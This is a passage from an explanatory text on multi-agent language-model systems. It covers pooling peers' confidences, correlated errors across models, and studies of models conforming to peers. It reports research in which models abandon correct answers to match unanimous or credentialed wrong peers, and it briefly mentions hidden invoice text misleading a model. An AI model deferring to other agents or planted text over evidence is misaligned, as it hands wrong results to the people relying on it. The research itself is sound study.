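Suppose for now that the peers' errors are independent and that the amount can only be 4,200 or 2,400. Both peers are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree. If they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845.

A real invoice could be for almost any amount, so two peers that err independently will rarely give the same wrong figure, and their agreement is even stronger evidence. If their wrong answers matched one time in a hundred, agreement would raise the probability that their figure is correct to 0.998.

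According to Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, and in a group of fifteen, 95%.

None of this holds if the peers' errors have a common cause. For example, the invoice might print last year's total of 4,200 in bold above the 2,400 now due. Both peers may pick the bold figure, and ten more might do the same. Models can also share errors because their developers used much of the same training text or started from the same base model. And a peer that has read another's answer may just repeat it. The paying agent can avoid some of these shared errors by giving the second peer a different document, such as the delivery note, and by not showing it the first answer.

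### Pooling two confidences

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* combines two peers' confidences by adding or subtracting their log-odds. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the log-odds of the two calibrated confidences, and let σ turn log-odds back into a probability. Then

if the peers agree: confidence = σ(w · (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂))

if they disagree: confidence in the more confident peer's answer = σ(w · |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|)

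The dependence discount w lies between 0 and 1. When w is 1, the first formula gives the same 0.845 as the calculation above. A lower w accounts for evidence that the two peers share.

| w | Two peers at 0.7 agree | A peer at 0.9 disagrees with one at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 0.845 | 0.794 |
| 0.65 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| 0.6 | 0.734 | 0.692 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.663 |

At w = 0.5 the second peer adds nothing to the first, as if the agent had read the same answer twice. Two peers that read the same scan are probably closer to this end of the table than to the top. If two peers at 0.7 disagree, their answers cancel out and the result is 0.5 at any w.

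Both formulas treat a question as having only two possible answers. They therefore understate how much independent agreement on an amount would prove. They also overstate the confidence left after a disagreement, because both peers may be wrong.

The researchers fitted w for 30 pairs drawn from 14 open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The five question sets covered college subjects, yes-or-no questions about a passage, hate speech, and (in two sets) whether a writer supports a given position. After each pair debated for one round, a confidence gate replaced a model's first answer with its second only if the model's confidence, in log-odds, had risen by more than a threshold learned from separate data. The system then pooled the pair's two answers.

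The best w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. Applying the discount reduced the average calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence came from token probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models reported it themselves. It did not change which answers the system chose.

The pooled confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than the confidence of a single model or of a debate. The effect on accuracy was small, with average changes on each set ranging from −0.9 to +3.4 points compared with the better model of each pair. Debate without the gate lost 3 to 8 points on four of the sets and gained 4 points on the college subjects.

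The paper credits the gate and the pooling jointly for these results, but its own comparison suggests that the pooling was mostly responsible. Pooling the two first answers without any debate came within half a point of the full system on the main measure of confidence quality. If that holds for stronger models, a receiver can ask each peer once and skip the debate.

### Why ten peers may count as two

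The discount fitted to two peers is wrong for ten. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on voting in competition mathematics, uses a standard formula for the effective number of votes:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

Here N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6 independent votes, and no number of votes can count as more than 1/ρ, or 3.3. The formula is exact for the variance of an average but approximate for a vote.

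If w is the share of votes that count, then w = 1/(1 + ρ) for two peers, and the median discount of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.54. At that correlation, ten peers count as 1.7 independent ones. If all ten agree and each has a confidence of 0.7, the pooled probability is 0.81, and by this rule adding more peers would never raise it above 0.83. An agent that kept w at 0.65 for all ten would calculate 0.996. It would then pay without checking, because the payment costs used earlier require a probability of only 0.974. Five independent peers with the same confidence would provide enough evidence for that, since their agreement gives 0.986.

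### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines cases in which two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

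When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Sharing a base architecture added 8 points on the second, the only one where the researchers could test this. Agreement on wrong answers also rose with accuracy. On the first leaderboard, it was about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for two average models. A receiver that replaces two mediocre peers with two excellent ones will see fewer errors, but when both peers are wrong, their answers will match more often and so look like confirmation.

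*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

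The researchers' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat that by nearly ten points. If their errors had been independent, though, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. A receiver should ask the best model on a subject if it knows which one that is; otherwise, it will usually gain from a vote.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time, so the result doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group collectively has the answer.

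Running the same model again adds much less evidence than asking a different one. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions. Repeated runs of one model had a median error correlation of 1.00, where 1 means that two voters err together as much as possible. Pairs of open-weight models from different families averaged 0.58 to 0.60.

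They also derived how often a very large committee would still be wrong. If each model is right with probability p and all pairs have the same correlation ρ on this scale, the error rate of the majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are each wrong 20% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 leaves an error rate of 14% however many of them vote. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that the same limit applies to the best possible way of combining the answers, so a cleverer voting rule would not lower it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limit for averages of rough numerical estimates.

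### Why the measurements differ

These studies measure shared errors in different ways, so their numbers are not interchangeable. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 20 wrong, both are wrong on 10, and they give the same wrong answer on 6 of those 10.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | (70 + 6) / 100 | 76% |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 6 / 10 | 60% |
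| Same wrong answer when at least one is wrong (Tieman and Markou) | 6 / 30 | 20% |
| Correlation between being wrong | (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Latent correlation (Li and Hai) | Fitted to the same counts | About 0.6 |
| Chance that a shared answer is wrong | 6 / 76 | 8% |

Overall agreement rises with accuracy even if the models' errors are unrelated, because two good models agree whenever both are right. The measure that Kim and colleagues use avoids this problem but leaves out how often the two models fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026) count both in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. The latent correlation assumes that each model has a hidden score for every question and errs when that score falls below a cutoff. It measures how closely the two models' hidden scores move together, which makes models with different error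 rates easier to compare.

Tieman and Markou also correct for questions with one especially tempting wrong option, by comparing each pair of models with the other 36 in their study. This correction helps identify models that are unusually alike. A receiver should leave it out when deciding how far to trust an answer, because an error that every model makes still produces a wrong payment. It should use the measure in the last row of the table instead. The first model alone is wrong 20% of the time, but an answer that both models give is wrong only 8% of the time.

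Forecasts need another measure because they are probabilities. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs, or 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models work almost like a single forecaster.

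That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters knew nothing and their guesses varied independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86 on events that happen half the time. Spiro's better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. All three have since been replaced by newer models.

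### Voting, weighted voting and debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a simple vote with several forms of debate, using five copies of the same small model and seven sets of questions. In the debates shown here, each copy read all the others' answers between rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
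| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote did best on average, and longer debates did worse than short ones. Debate did slightly better than the vote on some sets, such as Qwen's answers to common-sense questions. Choi and colleagues explain the general pattern with a model of debate like the one described earlier, in which reading other answers doesn't change belief in the right answer on average.

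The type of question probably explains why copies of one model gained so much from voting when Li and Hai found almost no gain from repeated runs. Voting raised Qwen's score from 81% to 99% in arithmetic, but only from 78.7% to 79.4% in medicine. A slip in a calculation is unlikely to recur in the same form, so the other copies outvote it. Voting can't correct a false belief about a drug, because every copy repeats it. *Model Capability Dominates* tried to vary the errors by giving each voter a different strategy, such as working backwards, and reports that this failed.

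A simple vote also ignores differences in reliability. If errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is the log-odds of its calibrated confidence. A peer with 0.9 confidence then has a weight of 2.20 and outvotes two peers with 0.7 confidence, whose weights total 1.69. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites a comparison in which votes weighted by calibrated confidence did slightly better than unweighted votes and votes weighted by raw confidence.

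Related models can distort a vote as well. Suppose three versions of one model read an invoice as 4,200, and one model from each of two other families reads it as 2,400. A simple vote gives 4,200 by three to two. If each family gets one vote, 2,400 wins by two to one. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which examines models that read images as well as text, shows that voting by family is better when the families differ in size, each is right more than half the time, and errors are more alike within families than between them.

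The threshold for a decision doesn't have to be a simple majority either. Li and Hai let a committee approve an item only if at least k of its n members approved it, and chose k according to how bad a wrong approval and a wrong rejection would be. This lowered the average loss from 60.3 to 52.5. Taking the measured correlations into account lowered it only a little further, to 50.8, so most of the improvement came from weighing the two kinds of error. For the paying agent, which loses far more by paying a wrong amount than by waiting, the rule would require nearly unanimous approval.

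Even unanimous answers can mislead if the systems' errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones. For example, a forged invoice that fools one system may fool them all. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) therefore recommends examining the reasoning behind the answers as well as counting them. The paying agent could ask each peer where on the page it found the amount. If both point to the bold figure at the top, their agreement shows only that they read the same line.

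### When a second model helps, and how to choose it

A second model can be more useful when it disagrees than when it agrees. The two models in the 100-question example disagree on 24 questions, and the first model is wrong on 14 of these. A receiver who checks only those 24 would catch 14 of the first model's 20 errors. This method suits a batch of small invoices that the agent would otherwise pay without checking.

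Using a different model can also help against deliberate attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different models' errors were independent enough that majority voting in committees made automated graders more robust. For the same reason, hidden text in an invoice that misleads one model may not mislead another, unless the attacker has tested it on both.

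Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models' errors are independent, a system choosing which models to consult should take the most accurate ones. When errors are correlated, their method adds models one at a time, picking whichever provides the most new information about the right answer. They tested it with 12 models on yes-or-no versions of medical exam questions. Error correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families.

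Choosing models by accuracy alone put OpenAI models in the first four places. The new method also started with two OpenAI models, but then added Qwen, Kimi and Gemini models. With five models, its error rate was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A third method favoured models with different answers and gave too little weight to accuracy. It picked some models that were right only 66% of the time, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. These differences are small. GPT-5-chat, the best single model, had an error rate of about 17%, so the four extra calls per question lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point.

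Other work also finds that neither accuracy nor diversity is enough on its own. *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (2026) recommends combining models that succeed where others fail, but notes that a single right answer can still be passed over when there are several plausible wrong ones. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), one model writes the final answer from the others' proposals, and the most accurate proposer was not always the most useful to it. A receiver should therefore test a new peer together with the systems it already uses.

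Whether two models come from different companies only roughly predicts whether they make different errors. Kim et al. and Turkmen et al. found that models from the same company or family shared more errors. In the Colombian law test, however, models grouped by ability more than by company, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on shared wrong approvals after controlling for ability and type of task.

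The receiver's own past cases with known answers are a better guide. Suppose the invoice reader got 30 of 100 past invoices wrong, and the company runs two candidate systems on the same 100 invoices.

| | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 75 | 70 |
| Same answer as the reader | 89 | 65 |
| Wrong answers among these | 20 (22%) | 10 (15%) |
| Disagreements to check | 11 | 35 |
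| Reader's errors among these | 10 | 20 |

Candidate C is less accurate but catches twice as many of the reader's errors. It also leads to 24 more checks, so it is the better choice if missing an error is worse than doing about two and a half extra checks.

A receiver without settled cases could try the method that Tieman and Markou tested on 38 models. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much more a compression program shrank two models' texts together than separately. They then removed the part of that gain due only to how often each character occurred. Pairs whose texts shared less structure also shared fewer errors on ten unrelated tests. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 in the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 in the least similar fifth. Similarity in meaning alone did not show this pattern. They have not yet tested whether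 choosing dissimilar models produces better group answers.

For the new invoice, a second reading of the same scan would change little. At the median discount, agreement between the two readings raises the probability that 4,200 is correct from 0.70 to 0.75, still far below the 0.974 needed to pay the invoice without verifying it. The agent would learn more from the supplier's signed quote or the delivery note, even if the same invoice reader read it.

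## How language models change their answers after seeing peers

The pooling formulas above can allow for errors that peers share. But the paying agent is a language model that reads its peers' answers in its prompt. If its ledger shows 2,400 euros and six peers all answer 4,200, it may abandon the correct figure before any formula is applied.

### The standard experiment

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to pick the line that matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given an obviously wrong answer. People went along with the group on about 32% of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026). When one actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

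Researchers now run a similar test on language models. The model first answers a question alone. The researchers then show it several peers' answers and ask the question again. They usually write the peers' answers themselves. *Conformity* is a form of deference in which a model changes its answer to match what most peers say.

A *harmful revision* changes a right answer to a wrong one after a model sees its peers' answers, and a *beneficial revision* changes a wrong answer to a right one. The number of changed answers doesn't show whether the peers helped, because it counts both kinds. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and then changes 20 answers could end up with as few as 50 right or as many as 90.

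The two rates have different bases. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, combine them in a formula equivalent to

accuracy after = a·(1 − h) + (1 − a)·b

Here a is the model's accuracy before it sees its peers' answers, h is the share of right answers it gives up, and b is the share of wrong answers it corrects. With a = 0.7, h = 0.2 and b = 0.4, accuracy falls from 70% to 68%. The model corrects wrong answers at twice the rate it gives up right ones, but accuracy still falls because it started with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

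### Unanimous peers, right and wrong

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured both kinds of revision in four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets covering logic, science and common misconceptions. Each model answered a question, read six short statements such as "I go with (B)", and then answered again with its first answer still visible.

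In the unanimous groups, all six peers gave the right answer or all six gave the same wrong one. The researchers compared these with a mixed group, in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong answer.

| Model | Harmful revision: mixed peers | Harmful revision: all wrong | Beneficial revision: mixed peers | Beneficial revision: all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
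| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues found that models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 47.3 percentage points more often when their peers all gave the same wrong answer, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 18.8 points more often when their peers all gave the right answer. They conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

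The four models differed too much for the average to describe any one of them. Gemma rarely changed its answer, whatever its peers answered. Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time. Mistral's results went against the main finding, since right peers raised its beneficial revision by 15.5 points and wrong peers raised its harmful revision by only 9.6. Mistral was also unstable, changing 44% of its answers even when all six peers reported being unsure. Across the four models that rate was 25%, so some of the harmful revision probably has little to do with the peers' answers.

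Using the mixed group as the baseline also widens the gap. In that group, the right answer gets three votes and each wrong answer gets one, which already protects right answers and corrects some wrong ones. Switching to unanimous wrong peers can therefore do more harm than switching to unanimous right peers can do good. Qwen followed right and wrong groups about equally often, but measured from the mixed group, the increase is 43 points for right groups and 91 points for wrong ones.

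Qu and colleagues offer two explanations. The peers in their study gave only an answer letter, without reasons, which may make a model doubt a right answer without helping it solve a problem it got wrong. The questions a model first got wrong are also probably harder, which would limit how much any peer could help.

Wrong peers also changed answers that were already wrong. When all six peers backed the same wrong option, the models switched to it in 57% of the cases where their first answer was wrong, so errors that had differed became identical. A receiver that polls several systems after they have read one another's answers will therefore see more agreement than the evidence supports.

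### What larger models do

Other experiments use the model's answer without peers as the baseline, and most find that right peers change more answers than wrong ones. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built BenchForm, a set of 3,299 reasoning and language questions, and tested eleven models on it, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They ran each question separately with no peers, with six right peers and with six wrong peers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters against unanimous groups of four.

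| Models | Questions | Gave up a right answer to wrong peers | Accepted a correction from right peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BenchForm | 35% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | BenchForm | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen2 72B | BenchForm | 29% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | BenchForm | 10% | 29% |
| Average of 23 models | Academic subjects (MMLU) | 23% | 60% |
| Average of 23 models | Difficult science (GPQA) | 55% | 70% |
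| Average of 23 models | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 71% | 94% |

GPT-4o gave up 24% of its right BenchForm answers to wrong peers, and 38% when the same peers had answered earlier questions correctly.

These rates suggest that models respond somewhat more readily to right answers than to wrong ones. But a model that is right on most questions has more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct, as in the formula above. The 23 models were right on roughly three quarters of the MMLU questions. If unanimous groups were right half the time, regardless of the question, reading their answers would still have lowered the models' accuracy by about two percentage points.

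The paying agent usually hears from one peer. Hussain and Nielbo's models adopted a single wrong peer's answer in 11% of cases on MMLU, 37% on GPQA and 43% on SimpleQA. When a group of peers all gave the same wrong answer, the rate on MMLU ranged from 2% to 84% depending on the model. More accurate models adopted wrong answers less often (a correlation of −0.64), but the number of parameters a model used to answer made no difference. Weng and colleagues did find a large effect of size within the Qwen2 family, where the 7-billion-parameter model gave up 95% of its right answers and the 72-billion-parameter model gave up 29%. The two results are compatible because larger models in a family are usually more accurate.

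Some of the correct answers that models gave up were lucky guesses, and giving up a guess is not a failing. To exclude most of these guesses, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at correct answers that models had kept after seeing one peer's wrong answer. When models saw wrong answers from four peers, they still gave up 15% of those correct answers on MMLU and 34% on GPQA.

Song and colleagues built a harder test, KAIROS, in which the peers' answers depend on the model's own. They recorded the model's answer to a question, then had the peers support it, oppose it with the most plausible wrong option, or oppose it with an easier alternative. The easier alternative was the least plausible wrong option if the model was right, and the correct answer if it was wrong. Five small Qwen and Llama models lost more right answers than they gained. The test's design partly explains this, because a model that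 started out wrong saw peers give the correct answer in only one of the three conditions. When peers did give the correct answer, Qwen2.5-14B switched to it 67% of the time, even when those peers had disagreed with it on every earlier question.

### When models debate

Peers in a real debate give reasons, which might help a model tell good answers from bad ones. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in ten groups of three, some with copies of one model and others mixed. Each model explained its answer, read the others' explanations and revised its answer over two rounds. The researchers compared the majority vote on the first answers with the majority vote on the last.

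On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups by 0.8 to 8.0 points, though the smaller losses are within the margin of error. On MMLU, seven groups lost accuracy and three gained. The worst result came from the group of one Llama and two Mistral models, which fell from 40% to 28%. The group with one of each model rose from 58% to 63%. On school mathematics problems, six groups gained accuracy and four lost.

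More models changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others shared it. Some models kept a right answer through the first round but abandoned it in the second, which fits the earlier finding that long debates did worse than short ones. Explanations are evidently not enough to stop models from abandoning right answers, at least when the models are this weak.

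Hussain and Nielbo tested how models respond to wrong answers from scripted peers. On MMLU, adding a one-line reason to a wrong answer raised the rate at which models adopted it from 22.8% to 24.9%, while stating the answer with great certainty lowered the rate to 18.6%.

### Titles and credentials

Developers often give agents roles such as "reviewer" or "team leader" to divide up the work. Qu and colleagues tested the effect of such labels by giving one of the six peers a title such as "research director". In mixed groups, the title raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. In unanimous groups, it raised each rate by only two or three percentage points.

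Qu and colleagues also showed models six peers, with the titled peers giving one answer and the untitled peers another. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models switched to the titled peers' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the titles, but the titled side also grew from a minority of one to a majority of five. The experiment can't separate the two effects, so the single-title comparison is better evidence of how much a title adds.

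A credential that sounds relevant to reliability can have a larger effect. Soffer and colleagues showed twelve open-weight models seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 19.6% when they were labeled "safety-aligned" and 6.2% when they were labeled as not safety-aligned. The label carried no information about the question, and a dishonest peer could easily add one to its own reply.

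### How far the results carry over

Controlled tests of the leading commercial models of 2026 appear scarce. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) refers to evidence of substantial conformity across a range of frontier models, but the detailed measurements above come from open-weight models and older commercial ones such as GPT-4o. Current models may well do better, since conformity falls as accuracy rises. Many also reason before they answer, a feature Hussain and Nielbo switched off for most of their tests. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the adoption of wrong answers from 13.3% to 6.7%.

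The simulated peers are also only a rough substitute for AI systems. Qu and colleagues gave theirs names such as Mary and Jack and introduced them to the model as "other people", while Hussain and Nielbo described theirs as models. Whether a peer is presented as human or AI seems to make some difference, since Soffer and colleagues found somewhat more conformity to peers labelled as AI assistants. The paying agent can ask a peer for its source or look up the answer, but the models in these experiments could do neither.

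### Three explanations

One explanation is that developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained this way may learn to agree with whoever is in the conversation, especially if the peers' answers arrive in the user's message. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this tendency by telling models they would earn a payoff only for right answers. Harmful revisions did not fall significantly, and in many cases they rose. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because one sentence in a prompt may be too weak to undo a habit learned in training. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without such ratings.

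Another explanation is that models can't tell a good argument from a bad one on the questions where it matters. This fits both the debates and Hussain and Nielbo's comparison of the 57 subjects in MMLU. The less accurate the models were in a subject, the more often they gave up right answers, with a correlation of −0.92. On SimpleQA, they gave in to peers more often on dates and numbers than on people's names, which also fits, since a model has little to check a remembered date against.

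The models may also be updating sensibly. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model and its four peers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and all four peers contradict the model, the chance that the model is right falls from 80% to 1.5%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.54, as estimated earlier from pairs of models, the four peers count as about one and a half independent peers, and the chance falls to 33%. Both chances are below 50%, so the model should switch in either case.

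In the experiments, however, the researchers decided which groups would be right, so agreement among the peers was not evidence that their answer was correct. The model had no way of knowing this. A high rate of harmful revision therefore shows how much harm wrong peers can do, but not that the model reasoned badly. On SimpleQA, the 23 models were right only 9% of the time alone, so following four unanimous peers would be a good policy in most real settings.

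### Telling deference from reasonable updating

Deference and reasonable updating can lead to the same answer, so researchers can't tell them apart from one changed answer. They should be able to tell by varying the evidence. A model that updates reasonably should change its answer more for peers with a better record, and more for four independent systems than for four copies of one peer. A meaningless label should hardly affect its answer.

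Under Bayes' rule, if a peer is right 80% of the time on a two-option question, its agreement should raise the log-odds of the model's answer by as much as its disagreement lowers them. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview instead gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. Together with the effect of titles, this is the best evidence that reasonable updating doesn't fully explain why models change their answers. Such models change their answers too readily when contradicted, even though they also favour an answer they can see is their own.

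Asking a model why it changed its answer is not a reliable way to find out whether its peers influenced it. Weng and colleagues asked two models this question after they had gone along with their peers. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases. Qwen2 72B did so in 7 of 260, although its answers had also changed in the presence of peers.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) measures how strongly a model's internal activity still represents its original premise after the model has given in to a majority. Four models gave in 8%, 25%, 39% and 90% of the time. In the model that gave in most, a version of Llama, the representation of the original premise was only 6% as strong as when its peers had agreed with it. In the two middle models it was 35% and 45% as strong, which suggests that they had not simply replaced one belief with another. The paper treats these ratios as an observation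 because they compare different sets of questions. In two of the models, mentioning an alternative weakened the representation about as much as giving in did.

### Which remedies keep the corrections

An instruction to stand firm will prevent some harmful revisions, but it can also block beneficial ones. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when peers all gave the same wrong answer, but it also cut beneficial revision from 52.7% to 32.5% when they all gave the right one. The model's earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation, and models that had reasoned to a wrong answer tended to keep it. Asking models to reflect on the conversation and revise if necessary had a similar effect, mostly because they returned to their first answers.

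Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model, rather than its peers, is right when they disagree. Reasoning saved 27.4 of every 100 right answers under attack but lost 20.2 of every 100 corrections, so it raises accuracy only if the model is right in these conflicts more than 0.74 times (20.2/27.4) as often as its peers. The table gives this break-even ratio for other remedies.

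| Remedy | Right answers kept (points) | Corrections accepted (points) | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (Qu and colleagues) | +27.4 | −20.2 | 0.74 |
| Reflection (Qu and colleagues) | +22.7 | −19.3 | 0.85 |
| Reflection (Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU) | +7.9 | −15.3 | 1.9 |
| Persona of an independent thinker (same) | +4.5 | −9.5 | 2.1 |
| Instruction to decide on the merits (same) | +4.9 | −10.7 | 2.2 |
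| Reasoning, subjects where the answer can be worked out (same) | +7.2 | +9.6 | Helps at any ratio |
| Reasoning, subjects that rely on recall (same) | +0.9 | −1.3 | No clear effect |

In the company's settled disagreements, the ledger was right half as often as the invoice reader, a ratio of 0.5. An agent with that record would become less accurate under any of the first five remedies. The ratios are only a rough guide, because they come from unanimous groups, whereas the invoice reader is a single peer.

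On each dataset, the five instructions Hussain and Nielbo tested fell close to a single line on which more resistance to wrong peers came with less openness to right ones. They had written one instruction, to decide on the merits, specifically to avoid this trade-off, but it failed. They argue that no wording could succeed, because a confident wrong peer and a confident right one look the same in the prompt.

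Reasoning through a question gives a model information that doesn't come from its peers. It improved both measures in the 20 MMLU subjects that Hussain and Nielbo classed as derivable, mainly mathematics and the physical sciences. They chose this grouping after seeing a similar pattern across their datasets, so it needs to be tested on new questions. Reasoning did not improve both measures on GPQA, whose answers can also be derived. The models answered only 37% of those questions correctly, and a failed derivation provides no evidence about the right answer. This may also explain why Qu and colleagues' smaller models made so many fewer corrections when they reasoned.

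Hussain and Nielbo recommend that an agent work out its answer before it sees its peers' answers, but in their own experiment the models saw the peers' answers first. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, models that reasoned first became harder to correct. Storing the early answer outside the conversation, as suggested earlier for contradiction checks, would probably reduce this problem. Hussain and Nielbo expect looking up a document or calling a tool to work better still, including on questions of recall, but they have not tested this.

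Adding a dissenting peer helps if the dissenter is right. One correct peer in an otherwise wrong group reduced the rate of adopting wrong answers by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. A "devil's advocate" that gave a different wrong answer did not reliably help. A developer who doesn't know the right answer can't choose a dissenter that has it. For debates, Zhu and colleagues propose generating more first answers than the debate needs and starting from the subset with the most distinct answers. This makes it more likely that at least one model starts with the right answer, but it doesn't make the others more likely to adopt it.

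Training can improve both a model's resistance to misleading persuasion and its willingness to accept correction. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained only to resist persuasion became poor at accepting correction, while models trained only to accept persuasion became easy to mislead. Training on both kinds of example gave the best overall accuracy. When a strong and a weak Llama model trained this way discussed a question, the team did well whichever model spoke first.

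Song and colleagues trained their small models on conversations that included peers' answers and rewarded them for correct final answers. The best version was right 60.7% of the time in KAIROS, compared with 52.4% for models given a prompt that encouraged independence. When Qwen2.5-14B faced the most plausible wrong answers, this type of training raised the share of its right answers that it kept from 54.0% to 57.7%, and the share of its wrong answers that it corrected from 13.9% to 16.7%. Song and colleagues write in their abstract that the best training made models less robust to social influence than the untrained versions, but in their results section they describe the models' robustness as comparable.

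A company that rents its model can't retrain it, but it can give the paying agent a way to check an amount. If the agent's figure is 2,400 and six peers say 4,200, the agent can use ordinary code to add up the invoice lines. It then has a reason to keep its figure if the total is 2,400, however many peers disagree, or to doubt the ledger if the total is 4,200.

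## Using a peer's track record, role and identity

Suppose the next bill is a handwritten note for a single sum, sent as a photograph that the paying agent can't open. The invoice reader can open it and reports an amount, but the paying agent can't check that amount by adding up the lines of the bill. It should call the supplier if the bill is large, but for a 30-euro bill the call would cost more than most errors, so the agent has to rely on what it knows about the reader.

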